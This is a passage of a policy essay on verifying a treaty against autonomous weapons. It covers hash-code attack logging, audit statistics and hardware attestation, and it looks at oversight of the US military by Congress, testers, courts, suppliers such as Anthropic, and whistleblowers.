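Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, a retired German physicist, proposed a way to make such files trustworthy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), and Altmann refined the proposal in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). They have in mind a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones, as long as an accountable person orders each attack. It could exempt supervised defences against incoming munitions (level 1) when people would be too slow. Because an army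 can change a weapon's software after an inspection, the treaty body would check for human control after each attack instead of relying on software inspections.

### How the records work

The scheme depends on *hash codes*, short strings of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one bit gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its code. An army can therefore hand over a video's code soon after an attack without revealing what the video shows, and it cannot later swap in a different video, because the codes would not match.

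Suppose an operator uses a reusable drone to fire a missile at a truck. The scheme would work like this:

1. The control station records the picture on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These could come from physical keys that the two must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
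2. At 14:10:05 the operator orders the drone to fire. A "glass box" at the control station computes a hash code of the record and stamps it with the time. The box gets its name because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. The record itself stays in the army's own "black box".
3. At 14:10:06 the missile leaves the drone. A second glass box on the drone detects the launch, notes the time and computes a hash code of the drone's own data.
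4. The control station sends its code and time stamp to the drone, which stores them.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty body periodically download the codes from both boxes and check that the boxes still work properly.
6. Months later, the treaty body asks for the original record and computes its hash code again. If the new code matches the old one, the army has handed over the record it made at the time.

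The time stamps show that the order came before the launch and so could have caused it. The code stored on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that control station. The treaty body holds only codes and times until it asks for an original.

Many attack drones explode on their targets, which would destroy the second box. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both codes. This is weaker evidence, because both codes then come from equipment in the army's possession. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has locked on to a truck, the record would show that a person chose the truck, but not that the drone hit that truck rather than another. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

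A matching code also doesn't prove that the original record was genuine. An army could feed a staged video into the control station's recorder while a drone attacked by itself. But it would have to prepare the video before the attack and make it match the attack's place, time and damage, which is much harder than editing a file a year later.

### Checking 300 attacks out of 10,000

The treaty body could check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. Suppose an army logs 10,000 attacks, including 100 that no person ordered. The treaty body picks 300 records at random, and its examiners can tell from each record whether a person ordered the attack. For each attack picked, there is about a 99 percent chance that a person ordered it, so the chance that people ordered all 300 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The check therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one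 violation.

Rarer violations are much harder to find:

| Attacks without a human order, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random checks therefore work well for revealing routine autonomous attacks, but they would probably miss a single secret mission, such as the alleged test of ten drones near Chasiv Yar. Detection also depends on the examiners' skill. If they recognised only half of the bad records, the 95 percent chance of detection in the first row would fall to 78 percent.

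The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of the war. If 1 percent of the roughly 820,000 successful strikes that Ukraine counted in 2025 had lacked a human order, 300 random checks would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such strike. That is a manageable number. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University.

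All of this assumes that the army logged every attack. If it never logged the 100 bad ones, the treaty body would find none of them, even if it checked all 9,900 remaining records.

### How an army could get round it

To find unlogged attacks, the treaty body needs a list of attacks that doesn't come from the army. Altmann suggests collecting information from witnesses and searching the internet, and investigators could also use wreckage and satellite images. They would then ask the army for its record of each attack. If 1 percent of attacks were unlogged, a random list of 200 attacks would have about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them.

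The army could claim that artillery caused the damage, or it could hand over the record of a different attack. Time stamps alone would not reveal the substitution. Ukraine's count for 2025 averages one successful strike every 38 seconds, and an army attacking that often would nearly always have a logged attack at about the right time. But the video would also have to show the right road and truck, which investigators could compare with photographs of the scene.

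Honest armies would also lose records, because shells and drones hit control stations. If enemy fire destroyed 2 percent of the records, those gaps would outnumber the violations in the example. Altmann's option of copying the codes to a national server, from which the treaty body could download them, would preserve proof that a record had existed, but the army would also need to back up the records themselves.

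Even with these gaps, the scheme would improve on the forensic methods in the previous section, which require investigators who find a drone with no receiver to show that software chose the target. Under the scheme, investigators could instead ask the army for a record, and an army that repeatedly failed to produce one would have to explain why.

Gubrud and Altmann add that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. That seems right for a swarm designed to destroy warships, but it is much less convincing for a quadcopter that attacks anything that moves, since a small team could test one in a field.

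If a soldier approved every target the software proposed without judging any of them, the record would still show a human order for each attack. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and weigh the likely harm "without relying on machine assessment". A commander without that information would have to hold fire. The operator might also have to take one clear action to select the target and another to attack it.

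These standards are stricter than current practice, and the records would help enforce them. Examiners could tell from the records that an operator had approved 50 attacks at 20 seconds each, but not whether the operator was thinking or had given in to automation bias. The scheme also covers only uncrewed weapons, so the treaty body would receive no record when a piloted aircraft bombed a target that Lavender had proposed.

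*Cheap drones.* Altmann argues that the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. He is probably right about storage. Suppose an army makes 22,500 attack attempts a day, ten times Ukraine's daily average of successful strikes, and keeps two one-minute videos of each attempt, at about 40 megabytes per video. The videos would take up 1.8 terabytes a day, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and the hash codes would take up less than a megabyte.

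Inspections would be the larger expense. If an army had 5,000 drone crews, visiting each control station once a year would take more visits than the nuclear agency's total of about 3,000 activities. Inspectors could avoid most of the travel by downloading the codes from a national server, but they would still need to visit some crews to check that the glass boxes were genuine. Crews at the front also build and modify their own equipment, so a box that works with one control station might not work with another.

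*Allies and armed groups.* The scheme binds only states that join. A member could arm a militia, or an ally that hadn't joined, and still truthfully say that its soldiers had ordered each of its own attacks. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore forbid members to transfer autonomous weapons or broker such transfers. This may be one of the easier rules to check, because investigators can often trace a weapon to its supplier, as the UN panel did with the Kargu-2. The ban would do little to stop a group from building its own drones from commercial parts.

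### Why checking can expose secrets

The remaining weakness is military secrecy. A video that proves a person ordered an attack may also show how well the drone's camera works at night. Altmann replies that the army keeps the original until it no longer affects the fighting, which he thinks could take months but probably not much more than a year.

That protects the position of a unit that has since moved. It does less to protect facts that change slowly, such as the distance at which an operator can recognise a vehicle or how jamming affects the picture. An enemy could still use these facts a year later, and the war in Ukraine has lasted almost five years.

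Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main reason rivals fail to limit their weapons even when both would gain. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In their model, τ is the probability of detecting a violation, which rises as the inspected state opens up. If τ_min is the lowest value that deters cheating and τ_max is the highest that is safe for the inspected state, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when

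τ_min ≤ τ_max.

The audit example shows how this could stop a deal. Suppose a rival insists on a 95 percent chance of catching an army that breaks the rule in 1 percent of its attacks. The rival would need to check about 300 records. If the army's generals believe that handing over more than 100 would expose their methods, they can offer at most a 63 percent chance, and the talks fail. If the rival would accept a 50 percent chance, 69 records would be enough and both sides could sign.

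In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness carried no military risk, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further. The model therefore implies that the danger of providing proof is a bigger obstacle than governments' distrust of each other's promises.

Their historical cases support this. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage without inspections.

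According to Coe and Vaynman, transparency and security conflict most when the restricted item is small, quick to deploy, similar to permitted equipment and kept near other secrets. An autonomous drone has all these features. The hash codes help because they let an army commit to a record without showing it, but the conflict returns when the treaty body asks for the original.

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish", but the time stamps beside them would show how many attacks an army made and when it was busiest. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest sending the codes in daily or weekly batches. An army could also combine many codes into one, which would commit it to all the records without disclosing how many there were.

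The same method could let an army withhold part of a record. The army would compute codes for small pieces of a video and combine them, so it could hand over some pieces and keep others. Examiners would have to decide whether the missing pieces mattered. A single code for the whole video wouldn't allow this, because blurring a sensitive corner would change the code.

Better technology can make the conflict worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools that improve monitoring may also improve espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future software. That warning is about monitoring AI training, but it applies here too. Software that compared 300 strike videos might find patterns in an army's tactics that no human examiner would notice.

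How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

### Could the hardware prove it?

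Newer tools might let an army offer stronger proof while disclosing less information. Harack and colleagues rate verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious work. They think the logging scheme depends least on technology that doesn't exist yet, but that it would be politically difficult because human examiners would see the records.

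One alternative is to show that software cannot fire the weapon. In *AI Verification*, a 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors examine only the parts of a drone that control the use of force (its "verification zones"). The army could keep the rest secret, and a hash code of the inspected software would reveal later changes. This suits a drone that fires missiles better than one that dives onto its target, because a diving drone's steering is part of the attack. Harack and colleagues add that a computer elsewhere could send the order to fire. The drone would then need a radio link, so its owner would lose much of the advantage of autonomy.

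A chip could also prove which software it is running, through *remote attestation*. The chip computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with a secret key stored on the chip. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the software. Inspectors would therefore notice if the army replaced the version they had approved.

For a weapon, this raises several problems:

- The army has the chip and plenty of time to attack it in a laboratory. If it extracts the key, it can sign false reports. Even the security features of Nvidia's Hopper data-centre chips were not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.
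- The other side can't be sure the chip is honest. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, and nobody knows how to inspect them all without destroying it.
- Armies update drone software often, and inspectors would have to approve each version.
- The drone could carry a second computer that the check doesn't cover.

Harack and colleagues also describe a version that would work on wreckage. Both sides would watch as technicians loaded an approved program onto a drone, which would encrypt it with its own key and produce a fingerprint. If the drone later crashed, investigators could compare the fingerprint without being able to read the program. This would give them the reference copy they now lack for military drones. As far as the researchers know, nobody has built the necessary hardware, and their optimistic estimate is that building it would take several years.

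The most useful tool for the logging scheme may be a computer that examines the records without showing them to anyone. The two sides could guard it jointly, agree on the program it runs and let it report only whether each record passes. It could easily check that the keys were present and that the order came before the launch. Determining whether the commander had good reason to believe that a square was empty of civilians would be much harder. States could leave that question to human examiners and show them only a few of the records.

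A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it, has the same limit. Daley notes that it can restrict what leaks out but can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

### Why data-centre methods don't fit a drone

Much recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with the huge data centres where companies train their most capable models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that these centres are promising for verification because they are large enough to detect, governments can restrict access to the hardware, and inspectors can measure how much of it there is. *Summary* (2026), from the American AI-safety institute MIRI, similarly suggests that inspectors visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering.

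*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It describes six largely independent layers of checks, so a state that defeated one would still face the others. The proposal covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, whereas a drone may need only one small computer for a few minutes.

| Layer | In a data centre | On a small attack drone |
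|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chip | The chip logs its activity for confidential analysis | Possible in principle, but the army holds the chip and may lose it in the attack |
| 2. Devices that read traffic between chips | They compare the traffic with what the owner declared | A single chip has no such traffic |
| 3. Sensors, such as power meters | They show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The power used in a short flight reveals little about who chose the target |
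| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could work, because people still program and launch the drones |
| 5. Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Could work, if the army makes its crews available |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden centres and undeclared work | Could work, but small workshops are much harder to find |

The first three layers need substantial research even for data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

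Counting chips also wouldn't show whether a person ordered each attack. A data centre full of undeclared chips suggests a hidden training run, but a warehouse full of drone computers could be meant for terminal guidance, which a ban would allow. These computers are also cheap and easy to buy.

Data-centre methods may be more useful for level 4, where software runs targeting across a campaign. A system that combines large language models with hundreds of data feeds needs far more computing than a drone, and part of the system may run in a few large data centres. Inspectors could in principle check whether the software there waits for a person to approve each target. But these centres would hold more military secrets than almost any other place, so the army would have even stronger reasons to keep inspectors out.

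### What states could do without a treaty

Governments could try parts of the logging scheme before agreeing to ban anything. Altmann suggests using it as a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lets rivals see enough of each other's conduct to worry less. A state would keep secure records of its attacks and give the hash codes to an intermediary that both sides trust. If accused of an autonomous attack, the state could release the record, and the intermediary would use the hash code to confirm that nobody had altered it. If Turkey's allies in Libya had done this, they could have offered much better evidence that a person ordered each Kargu-2 strike.

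The state would still decide which records to release, and it would choose those that cleared it. Refusing to release a record would look suspicious, but the state could believably cite secrecy. The measure would be much more convincing if the state agreed in advance to release a few records chosen at random.

States could also exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European countries have done for tanks, and let foreign observers watch exercises. Observers could count how many operators flew a swarm, though they couldn't see its software settings.

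Engineers could begin testing now. Altmann wants them to build glass boxes, try them in simulations and look systematically for ways to cheat them. Later hardware tests would need governments to cooperate, as Britain and Norway did when they studied how to verify nuclear disarmament. It would help to start early. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. An effort of the same length that began in 2027 would finish in 2047.

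Countries that import weapons also have some influence. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) argues that African governments and regional bodies can use procurement to test suppliers' claims about AI-enabled weapons. A buyer could, for instance, refuse any drone that doesn't keep tamper-evident records. Exporting countries could set the same condition, which would be consistent with the case for export controls that iPRAW, an international panel of scientists, makes in its working paper *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020). Neither measure would affect armies that build their own drones, as Russia and Ukraine do.

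The German research institute GIGA considers existing voluntary measures "clearly insufficient" without treaty obligations and verification. They are insufficient against a government that wants to hide autonomous attacks, since it would not take part. A government that keeps a person in the loop has more reason to volunteer, because its denials are currently indistinguishable from everyone else's.

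## Who can check a military from within its own country?

Some people inside a country can already see its army's records or demand them, whereas a treaty body would have to ask for them. A legislator can hold back money until the defence ministry answers a question, and a military lawyer may be in the room when a commander approves a strike. They have far better access than a foreign inspector, but most are not allowed to repeat what they learn.

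| Who | What they can see | What secrecy or distance hides |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators on defence committees | Budgets, policy waivers, classified briefings | Most individual strikes; they cannot publish classified answers |
| Test offices | How a weapon behaves in trials, including its failures | How crews set it up in combat |
| Military lawyers | Weapon reviews, target files, rules of engagement | Often, why the software proposed a target; their advice stays confidential |
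| Courts | Whatever they order a party to disclose | Most targeting decisions, which many judges decline to review |
| Suppliers | The product before delivery | What the military does with it on a classified network |
| Whistleblowers | Their own part of the work | Everyone else's part; talking about it can mean prison |
| Journalists | Strike sites, survivors, leaked papers | Software settings and classified logs |

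### What Congress already learns

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how each of the last three annual US defence acts gave Congress more information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If it waives the senior review, it must tell the committees within 30 days which weapon the waiver covers, why it was granted, and how long it lasts. That notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

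Committee members should therefore know whether any weapon has gone through the senior review, which outsiders have been unable to find out. They learn less about what happens after the review. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. None of these reports has to describe a particular attack.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the Directive. The committees have a right to hear about any change, but the public does not. Even the committees depend on the Pentagon's cooperation, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of open disagreement between the two.

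### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put rules for military AI into law. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers lethal autonomous weapons. It also covers AI that helps staff validate a target or decide to attack it, which would include much of what the Maven system does.

| Subject | What the bill would require | Main limit |
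|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Operators can watch the weapon during its mission | Only "when appropriate given system design" |
| Means to stop it | Commanders or operators can intervene or end the attack at every stage | The same |
| Records | Data on target selection, the software's logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review | "To the maximum extent practicable", and the military keeps them |
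| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy that adapts, with more tests after important changes | Applies in full only to systems with moderate or high risk |
| Incidents | A central repository of malfunctions, near misses and targets chosen against the commander's intent, even if the weapon did not fire | No duty to publish anything |
| Nuclear weapons | No use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate one | Does not cover early warning or the choice of nuclear targets |

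The duty to keep records is the most useful of these for verification. It would add to American law roughly the traceability that the Geneva experts removed from their report in September. But the bill does not require hash codes or a copy held outside the military, so anyone checking the records would have to trust that nobody had edited them.

The supervision rule leaves room for exceptions. A drone with no radio link cannot be supervised in flight, so the Pentagon could argue that supervision is not "appropriate" to its design. The bill also calls for a means to deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways, and the two clauses would be hard to reconcile for such a drone.

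The definitions leave another gap. The bill does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because its terminal guidance looks for a "target class" that an operator chose before launch. Because "tank" is a class, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bill does not cover a drone that attacks any tank in a marked square, although the Directive does. A separate exemption weakens that argument, since it applies to terminal guidance only if a person designated an individual target and the software does not choose among several. The bill also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", and the same lawyer might argue that this includes Maven, despite the clause on targeting software.

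The bill would require only one senior official to approve a weapon before development, instead of the Directive's three. That official would be the under secretary for research or someone else the defence secretary picks, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs first. However, approval would lapse after three years, and officials would then have to review the weapon again.

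The rule that worries me most, near the end of the section, is that nothing in the section shall prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. Lawyers could read that as suspending the new duties when the military most wants to ignore them.

The Senate bill keeps the Directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack, and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Small Wars Journal therefore overstated the change when it reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would effectively override Trump's order on the Directive by keeping people in the kill chain. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with large parts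 of Kelly's added.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, and the next day the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's version, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from both bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had published a version that day. Congress still has to pass a final text and send it to the president, so the June rules show only what the committee wanted.

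Rules for targeting software may have the best prospects, because both chambers asked for such rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House wanted guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions to use force. The House also wanted procedures to identify which commander or operator had authorised each use of force.

### A test office with a third of its budget

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The Senate bill lists twelve things the office would have to ensure for autonomous weapons and targeting AI, including realistic trials and clear on-off controls.

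The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut about half its staff in 2025. The services run most of the trials, so the office could still read their results, but it would have fewer people to notice when a trial was too easy.

Testers need about 3,000 trials of a weapon to show that its error rate is below one in 1,000. If the cut left money for only 1,000 trials, they could show at best that the rate was below about three in 1,000, and nobody would know whether the weapon was good enough.

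Kelly's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would have given the office more power. It would have barred the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that picks targets without supervision until the director certified it, and required retesting after any significant software update. It would also have required the director to publish test standards within 18 months, and Congress to receive classified briefings on incidents twice a year. The committee's Section 1647 has none of these requirements. It makes the director responsible for the testing but gives the final check before fielding to the under secretary for research, whose job is also to develop new weapons.

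Congress can reject the cut, since a budget request is only a proposal. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Better access to the reports will not help much if the office can't afford the investigations behind them.

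### Lawyers and judges

Before a weapon enters service, military lawyers can ask what sets it off, how long it searches and how often it errs, as an inspector would. The Senate bill would require one legal review before development and another before fielding, so lawyers could compare what the engineers promised with what they built. Governments rarely publish such reviews, but Lawfare reported that the defence act for 2026 gives Congress some view of the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons.

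The lawyers also work for the people they advise. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks". A lawyer may still object to an unlawful weapon after that, but doing so takes more courage.

American judges usually decline to review the military's choice of targets. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the factory had been a legitimate target. If relatives of a family killed by an autonomous drone sued, their case would probably be dismissed in the same way.

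Israel's Supreme Court went further in 2006, ruling that after a targeted killing the army must hold an independent investigation into whether it identified the right person. The judges had in mind attacks on chosen individuals, and such investigations would be hard to sustain for a list as long as Lavender's. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people on it and each investigation took one investigator a week, 100 investigators would need about seven years.

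### Can a supplier set limits?

The committee wrote its rules after a dispute over whether a company could limit how the military used its AI. Bloomberg Tax linked the two in its headline, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

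Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon said that it needed to be free to use the software for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. The Pentagon has a good argument about who should make the rules in a democracy. But a company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the government could have bought from someone else without declaring Anthropic a risk.

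The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision cancels the other, because they concern separate designations.

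The appeals ruling makes suppliers a weaker check. To enforce a limit after delivery, a company has to keep some influence over the model, and the court accepted that this influence is a danger. A rival firm that wanted similar limits would now have reason to leave out any means of enforcing them.

A supplier also sees very little of how the military uses its AI. Hegseth has promised to put leading AI models on every classified network in his department. The military holds the logs on such networks, and the supplier normally receives neither the questions nor the answers. Some of the supplier's engineers may have security clearances, but they can't share what they learn with colleagues who don't have them. Anthropic's chief executive could not say whether Claude had helped to select targets in Iran.

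The company can still test a model before delivery and train it to refuse certain requests. But a request to rank twelve vehicles by military value looks the same in a training exercise as it does seconds before an automatic attack.

Another section of the Senate bill would make large AI contractors report security incidents to the Pentagon, which would have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The committees could learn that a model had been stolen or sabotaged, but they would learn little about targeting, because contractors cannot see it.

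A military can also replace a supplier that objects, as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven. Trump's June order told the Pentagon to speed up purchases of the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. One company's refusal therefore constrains the military only until another company agrees to supply it, unless Congress writes the first company's limits into law.

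### When somebody talks

Much of what the public knows about targeting software comes from people who were not supposed to discuss it. The Israeli officers who described Lavender did so anonymously. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about drone strikes. They showed that in one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison.

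The Senate bill would let operators report unreliable weapons "without fear of reprisal", but only inside the Pentagon, so outsiders would not hear of the reports. Internal reporting would still probably fix more faults than leaks do, since the people who receive the reports can change the software.

Journalists can sometimes disprove an official account without secret documents. On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon said it had stopped a car bomb, and its top general called the strike "righteous". Reporters from the New York Times traced the driver's day through security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, and found that he was an aid worker who had been loading water containers. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks. The reporters could not have used the same methods to show whether a person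 or a program chose the car as the target.

Reporters have since lost some of their access. In October 2025, most major American news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting.

### The Dutch experience

The Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order, so members can debate a mission before the first strike. Advance notice did not help members learn about one of the worst results of the mission in Iraq. In June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, and the explosives inside blew up much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 people. The defence minister gave parliament incorrect information about civilian deaths, and the public did not learn that the aircraft was Dutch until October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and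 the newspaper NRC reported it.

An independent commission concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied on American intelligence without enough insight of its own. The pilot, the ministry and parliament all depended on a target file that another country had compiled. If an ally's software had proposed the factory as a target, Dutch investigators would have needed American records to find out how.

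The Dutch parliament can therefore learn more than Congress about a mission before it begins, while Congress receives more regular information about autonomous weapons. Neither arrangement guarantees a prompt and honest account of a particular attack.

### Would any of this reassure a rival?

The absence of a scandal in an open society gives a rival a kind of evidence that no inspector can supply. Suppose 50 people know about a secret programme of autonomous attacks, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for five years is about 8 percent (0.99²⁵⁰). If each person is ten times less likely to expose it, because talking is more dangerous and no newspaper would print the story, the chance rises to about 78 percent.

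A foreign analyst who initially gave the programme a 50 percent chance of existing could, after five years without public reports of it, lower that estimate to about 8 percent for the open country but only to 44 percent for the closed one. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who share a secret also share reasons to keep it. But the difference between the two countries is real, and it is larger for routine use, which thousands of soldiers would know about, than for one test by a small team. The alleged test near Chasiv Yar stayed out of the news for about two years, until a drone maker chose to describe it.

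A rival would still have good reasons to doubt American assurances. A Chinese planner can read the Senate bill but can't attend the classified briefings, and would surely notice the clause about wartime. Congress can repeal a law a year after passing it. These checks are also better at exposing an established practice than at proving that a person ordered a particular strike, which is what two governments would be arguing about in a crisis.

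In Russia, a law passed in March 2022 allows prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading what the authorities call false information about the army. In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no independent legislature or court can demand their records. Outsiders have to rely on wreckage, intercepted messages, exiled journalists, and component traders.

This imbalance would complicate any agreement. The United States could argue that its laws, hearings and newspapers already reveal much of what its military does, and ask China to compensate by admitting inspectors. China could reply that press reports are no substitute for inspections, and that leaks in the United States do not oblige it to open its own bases.
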